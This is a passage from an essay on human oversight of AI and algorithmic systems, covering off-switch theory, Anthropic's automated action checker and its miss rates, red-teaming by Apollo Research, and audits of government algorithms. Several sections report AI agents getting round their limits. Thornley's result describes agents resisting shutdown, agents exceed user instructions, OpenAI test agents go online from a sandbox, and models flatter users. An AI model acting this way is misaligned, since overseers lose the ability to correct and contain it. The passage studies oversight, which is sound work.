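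A machine may also misunderstand the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It estimates that the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. On those figures, if the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or the reverse, once in 80 answers, it does better by not asking.

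Neth adds that some machines might not value the information. An agent that maximises expected value should favour free information only if it is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, but such an agent can have reason to avoid information that might mislead it.

Even a person who reasons perfectly may know less than the machine about the task. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations of computer and code are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth 3 on an old computer and −1 on a new one, where it merely fails. Code for the new system is worth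 5 on a new computer and −5 on an old one, which it crashes.

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without seeing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An assistant that aims only at her benefit will therefore sometimes run code without asking her.

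Garber and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. In this example, one word is enough. After thousands of steps, she might need hours to read a full report. Partial reports do not reliably help, and in some cases the assistant defers less often under the best policy when limited communication is added.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts an objection that the research institute MIRI raised against Russell's group. The objection is that a machine that defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from watching them. This does little harm if it has learned correctly. But if its designers gave it a faulty way of working out what people want, it may become confident in a wrong answer and stop accepting correction, so the off switch would fail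 when people most needed it. The argument therefore depends on whether designers can specify how a machine should learn people's wishes well enough to prevent this.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. This gives reason to doubt that ordinary good design will produce an obedient agent.

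It is also unclear how well this describes existing agents. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to calculating expected values. Developers can still train a model to ask questions. Anthropic says it trains Claude to do so when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This behaviour is useful, but it comes from training, and no theorem guarantees it.

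### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would avoid these problems by not building agents that can act entirely without people. Mitchell and colleagues, cited in Anthropic's study, argued in 2025 that nobody should develop such agents because the risk grows with their autonomy. The more steps an agent takes without a person, the more harm one mistake can do before anybody sees it, as happened at Hugging Face.

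One objection to banning fully autonomous agents is that much of what agents do is harmless, and requiring a person at every stage would lead people to approve actions out of boredom, as Anthropic's testers did. A ban would also have to define "fully autonomous". An agent that sorts photographs overnight without supervision is fully autonomous in one sense, but few people would worry about it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers a more practical starting point by treating an agent's autonomy as something developers can choose, however capable the agent is. The benefits office could let its agent read files and draft letters all night but give it no means of suspending a payment. The caseworker would then have one decision to make about the cleaner, with the payslip attached, instead of dozens of commands to approve. This kind of limit works even if nobody is paying attention at three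 in the morning, but only if the agent cannot get round it. OpenAI's agents had gone online from a test environment that was meant to keep them offline.

### Letting another AI check the agent

A second AI system might be able to check an agent's steps when people cannot read them all. Anthropic has made such a checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. It examines actions that could do damage and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In one case inside the company, the checker blocked an agent from publishing a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed.

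The checker stopped 937 (89 percent) of the commands that Anthropic showed to its 1,053 testers, and did not get worse as sessions went on. In real sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for was also less common with the checker (2.4 percent) than with manual approval (6.3 percent). That comparison is weaker, because users chose their own settings and another AI model graded the harm.

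The checker did less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not authorise an agent to erase the work's history. Anthropic wrote that the checker was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

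Having a person review what the checker approves may add less protection than hoped. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker let through, or about 5 percent, compared with nearly 15 percent of those it blocked. The commands that the checker missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. These testers did not know what the checker had decided. Someone who sees its approval first may look even less closely because of automation bias.

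Designers can make the checker more independent of the agent. Anthropic's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence what it approves. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. An office could also use a checker from a different developer, which might not miss the same problems as the agent. A checker can also block legitimate work. Hugging Face's team complained that safety filters in leading AI models blocked part of their analysis of the attack.

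Someone still has to check the checker's work, and reading a random sample of its approvals is a poor way to do it. Suppose 30,000 agents take three million actions an hour, of which 300 are dangerous. A checker that misses 17 percent of the dangerous actions would approve 51 of them. A person would have to read about 59,000 approvals, on average, to find one.

It takes far less work to plant dangerous commands and count how many the checker stops, as Anthropic did with its testers. A thousand planted commands would measure a miss rate of 17 percent to within two or three percentage points. Someone other than the checker's builders should write the commands, because the builders will tend to test for dangers they have already thought of. Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack its checker with invented cases, and used the results to reduce the miss rate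 on those cases from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Apollo had kept back, the revised checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

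## How institutions can test and support oversight

Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each test session, which let it measure how rarely testers stopped one. Governments have asked for human oversight without asking for tests of this kind. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, covers 41 laws, bills, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. None required an agency to check, before using a system, whether its staff could oversee it.

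### Green's objections to current policies

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions, many of them modeled on the GDPR's Article 22. Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's federal directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision where the impact is high. The company behind COMPAS, a program that predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again, wrote that agencies should encourage staff to override its scores where appropriate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but it generally means that the reviewer is allowed to disagree with the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

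Green argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in courts and child welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Reviewers with discretion often override outputs they should have accepted, explanations can make them trust bad advice more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. The evidence is more mixed than this suggests. The clinicians who read knee scans caught most of the AI's errors, and Green himself mentions that Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many faulty scores. But an agency can't know whether its own staff would catch errors as well unless it tests them.

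Green also objects that promising human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a poor system, and that the reviewer takes the blame when the system fails. This objection would hold even if reviewers were good at the job. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief admitted that the program was wrong 96 percent of the time, so a detective using it would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a program into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

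Green finds the same pattern in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this circular. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that isn't allowed to change any. The court may have meant only that a score must not determine a sentence by itself, which is a coherent rule. But the court also doubted the tool's accuracy, and giving judges discretion does not make the tool more accurate.

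### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes moving the main check from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in a written report. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by police, because he thinks they would be unjust even if accurate. For other uses, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust here means that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests for that task and that outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

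| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with an algorithm where research shows that it helps | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with an algorithm where research shows that it helps |

Adding up a claimant's wages for April needs almost no discretion, so a benefits office might automate it. The office might still have a caseworker decide whether the claimant meant to hide income, because that needs a good deal of discretion.

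If a person and an algorithm are to work together, an agency has to test them together. Green would start with cheap online experiments on members of the public to find the obvious problems, and then test the people who will do the job. Suppose forty caseworkers each judge fifty old claims with known answers. They get 12% wrong without the software and 9% wrong with it, while the software alone gets 7% wrong. These results support buying the software, but they aren't evidence that caseworkers will catch its mistakes. After adopting the software, the agency would record overrides and check them for problems such as racial disparities.

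The agency would then publish its report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to hold a public meeting and then get the council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for new regulations, which requires them to publish a proposal and respond to comments.

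A national agency can easily spare forty caseworkers for a day, but a town with three caseworkers could not run the test. Towns could share results, though Green warns that the way staff use an algorithm depends on local details and changes over time. Delay can also harm people. If a new system would prevent 40 wrongful suspensions a month, a six-month approval process leaves 240 people without money they are owed. In Australia, though, a few months of testing before Robodebt would have been well worth the delay.

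Public approval is the weaker half of the plan. Most voters do not claim benefits, and many would support a fraud system that was too hard on those who do. A council can approve an unfair system even after reading an excellent report, so claimants would still need rights they can enforce in court.

### Why some individual review remains

Approval covers the system as a whole, but the cleaner's problem is with one flag. Green accepts that governments should not simply remove the reviewers. The EDPS explains that if staff check only a sample of decisions, they find errors after the harm has happened, and people outside the sample get no correction.

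Suppose the office gets 2,000 flags a month, of which 100 are wrong, and an auditor checks one flag in twenty. She will find about five of the wrong ones, and the people affected by the other 95 will not be told. If a faulty data link made 30 percent of flags wrong, about 30 of the 100 she checked would be wrong, and she would notice within days. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system has broken, but it does little to protect any particular claimant. The EDPS suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and including in the sample every group of people the system might treat differently.

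In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) opposes human oversight. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore the AI's advice when it would help them most. He recommends that decision makers bind themselves in advance to following the AI.

Committing to follow an AI's judgment makes sense where the AI is better than the person and stays better. Allegheny County's tool did not stay reliable, and staff who had made that commitment would have had to follow its faulty scores. An office could specify when the commitment lapses. Caseworkers might follow the fraud score unless a document contradicted it or the number of flags had suddenly doubled. The cleaner's payslip would then allow the caseworker to reject his flag.

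### Deciding what the person is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) think that lawmakers usually add a person to an algorithmic system without deciding what she should do. Lawmakers see a weakness in the algorithm, assume a person will make up for it, and forget that the combination has its own problems. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

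The EDPS gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing installed software that automatically adjusted the plane's stabiliser, and expected pilots to handle anything unusual. The software sometimes pushed the nose down without warning. Pilots knew too little about it and had too little training, so they struggled to override it, and two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person overseeing an AI system might have, including correcting errors, keeping things going when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, being accountable, and slowing the process down. What the person needs depends on the role. A caseworker who corrects errors needs the claimant's payslip and enough time to read it. One who protects the claimant's dignity has to talk to him, and might do that well without ever finding a mistake.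 One who takes over when the system fails needs regular practice at judging claims without it.

When one person has several roles, those roles can conflict. For example, a caseworker cannot both slow decisions down and clear ninety flags a day. If the agency wrote down what her role involves, it would at least have to notice the conflict.

The three lawyers also want regulators to regulate the whole arrangement of people, machines and workplace, as they do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly because they disagree among themselves. In a footnote, they describe one of the three as a "techno-utopian" and the other two as having the outlook of a "progress-hating monster". Their shared advice is more persuasive because it does not depend on liking or disliking the technology.

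### Layers of oversight

After a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, Gaube and colleagues proposed dividing oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people look at many outputs together and change the system or the way staff use it. A caseworker who sees one flag at a time, for example, may never discover that the system misreads double wages. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening.

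One of the framework's worked examples is a program that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and can lower their scores. The hiring manager gets a warning when a recording is poor, and can ignore the score and judge the applicant herself. A technician compares scores between groups over time and can stop the program. A compliance officer decides whether a difference is unfair and suggests how to fix it. The manager could judge each applicant sensibly and still not know that a whole group was losing points, while the technician might see that pattern but not know whether any one applicant deserved the job.

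The scheme depends on these people telling each other what they find. If the caseworker rejects the flag on the cleaner but nobody tells the provider why, the system will flag the next person with two wages in April.

Institutions can also manage the overseer's workload, which most discussions of oversight leave out. In air traffic control, supervisors watch how much traffic each controller is handling, and can split a busy sector between two people or merge two quiet ones. A supervisor in the benefits office could similarly send part of the queue elsewhere, or hold back flags on a day when half the staff are ill.

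Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form for organisations and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the form revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But the experts who filled it in had helped to write the framework, and they did not measure whether it reduced harm. An office could also complete the form even if its caseworker confirms every AI recommendation.

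### The people around the overseer

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends more on relationships between people than on individual skill. Professionals learn much of what they know by asking colleagues and arguing with them. If a program gives a caseworker a confident answer, she may stop asking a colleague who knows, for example, that cleaning firms often pay late. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49 percent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. A caseworker who gets used to this may find criticism from colleagues harder to accept.

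Banks also wants professionals and developers to work together, with developers studying the workplace and professionals helping to repair data and monitor models. This fits the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, where overseers asked for contact with one another. Banks's argument is still a theory, and an office would have to test whether such contact leads caseworkers to catch more errors. Colleagues can also reinforce each other's mistakes, such as a belief that everyone in a certain trade cheats.

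The European Data Protection Supervisor advises organisations to give overseers stable contracts, reasonable hours and enough time for each case, and not to punish them for overriding the system. It says training should include examples of the system's failures, because research has found that experiencing them in training can reduce automation bias. It also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short tasks or questions during the shift that make overseers look again at what the system is doing.

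### Planning for overseers who fail

The legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or self-interested. The EDPS sets out his six principles, which rest on the idea from democratic theory that people have good reason to trust an institution that has prepared for its own failures.

In the benefits office, the agency would have to justify its use of the fraud system in a detailed report. Auditors would serve limited terms to keep them from growing too close to the provider. Several people would share the job of supervising decisions, and no single body would hold all the powers of oversight. The cleaner could challenge the agency in court. The agency would also have to disclose how it oversees the system, including how well its overseers performed in tests.

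Limited terms have a cost, because an auditor who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the system with her. Sharing decisions can help less than one might expect. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions, either after the first or at the same time without knowing the first answer. Take the caseworker who catches 40 percent of the wrong flags and rejects 1 percent of the correct ones, which leaves 79 mistakes in a month of 2,000 flags. Now add a second caseworker who is equally good and decides independently:

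- If a flag fails when either of them rejects it, 74 mistakes remain.
- If a flag fails only when both reject it, 84 remain, which is worse than having one caseworker.
- If a supervisor settles their disagreements and always gets them right, 36 remain.

Almost all of the benefit comes from settling the disagreements well. The supervisor would have only about 86 cases a month to review, which would take a little over a week at half an hour each. A real supervisor would sometimes be wrong, and two people in the same office tend to make the same mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller.

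### Measuring whether people catch errors

Override rates are easy to collect, and some official guidance treats a very low rate as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Green objects that overrides cannot fix a bad system, because people often override the wrong outputs. He argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Expecting a certain number of overrides can also do harm when the system is good. If 20 of 2,000 flags are wrong and the office expects its caseworker to reject 5 percent, she must reject 100, and at least 80 of those rejections will be mistakes. As with VioGén, a low rate is only a reason for the office to investigate.

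An organisation can measure attention directly by planting known errors. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments. The screener has to react to each threat and learns at once whether she caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the technique as a model for overseeing AI, because people become less vigilant when they rarely see a failure.

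Airports need to plant images of weapons because real weapons are too rare to show how reliably a screener detects them. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon and a screener checks 1,000 bags a day. She will screen a real weapon about once every hundred working days, and if she misses it, probably nobody will ever know. If the airport plants two images a day, it will have a hundred trials after ten weeks. If she catches 80 of them, her true detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent.

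The benefits office could add wrongly flagged, invented claims to the caseworker's queue and set up the software so that her decisions on them don't affect anyone's money. It should also count the correct flags she rejects, since someone who rejected every flag would catch every planted error. This count doesn't require invented claims, because the caseworker in the earlier example rejects about 59 flags a month and a colleague can recheck them all. The wrong flags she confirms are much harder to find because they are among more than 1,900 confirmations.

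Planted errors have weaknesses. The office can plant only the kinds of mistake it has already thought of, so no test would have included double wages before anyone knew about them. Staff may also learn to recognise the invented claims. Planting makes errors more common too, and people look harder when they expect to find something. If only one real flag in 900 is wrong, one planted error a day makes wrong flags eleven times as frequent, and the caseworker's score then reflects how alert she is during planting. If the office tested her for a month and stopped, it would probably overestimate her afterwards, whereas continued planting would both measure her performance and keep her alert.

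If managers punish caseworkers for each planted error they miss, staff will reject any system recommendation that looks slightly odd, and the office will pay more people who are cheating. If everyone misses the same error, that suggests a problem with the screen more than with the caseworkers.

### Outside auditors and their independence

An agency that tests its own staff has an interest in good results. The EDPS therefore calls for regular external audits of oversight, covering how heavily staff rely on the system, when they see its output, whether the screen is usable, and whether the workplace tolerates disagreement. But an audit is of little use if the organisation can choose what the auditor sees or ignore the findings.

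Oversight failed in two ways in England in 2020, when the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged little with the offer. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

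Evaluators with more access to a system tend to have less independence. Eticas was free to publish what it liked about the VioGén system, but the Spanish government had refused it access. Apollo Research could attack Anthropic's checker directly, but it did so at Anthropic's invitation. An evaluator who worked inside an AI company but answered to an outside body could in principle have both access and independence. She could read the logs, talk to the staff and plant her own errors.

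Her independence would depend on the terms of the arrangement. If the company pays her, can end her contract and approves what she publishes, she is closer to a consultant. Laux's principles suggest better terms, such as a fixed period of service, a narrow mandate and a duty to disclose the results. A company can't cancel a legally required audit after a bad report, but if it picks the auditor from several competing firms, it can still choose a lenient one next time.

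An embedded evaluator needs somebody to act on what she finds. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. An evaluator who saw the same alert and disagreed with them could have prevented the attack only if she had the power to stop the test, or could quickly reach someone outside the team who did.
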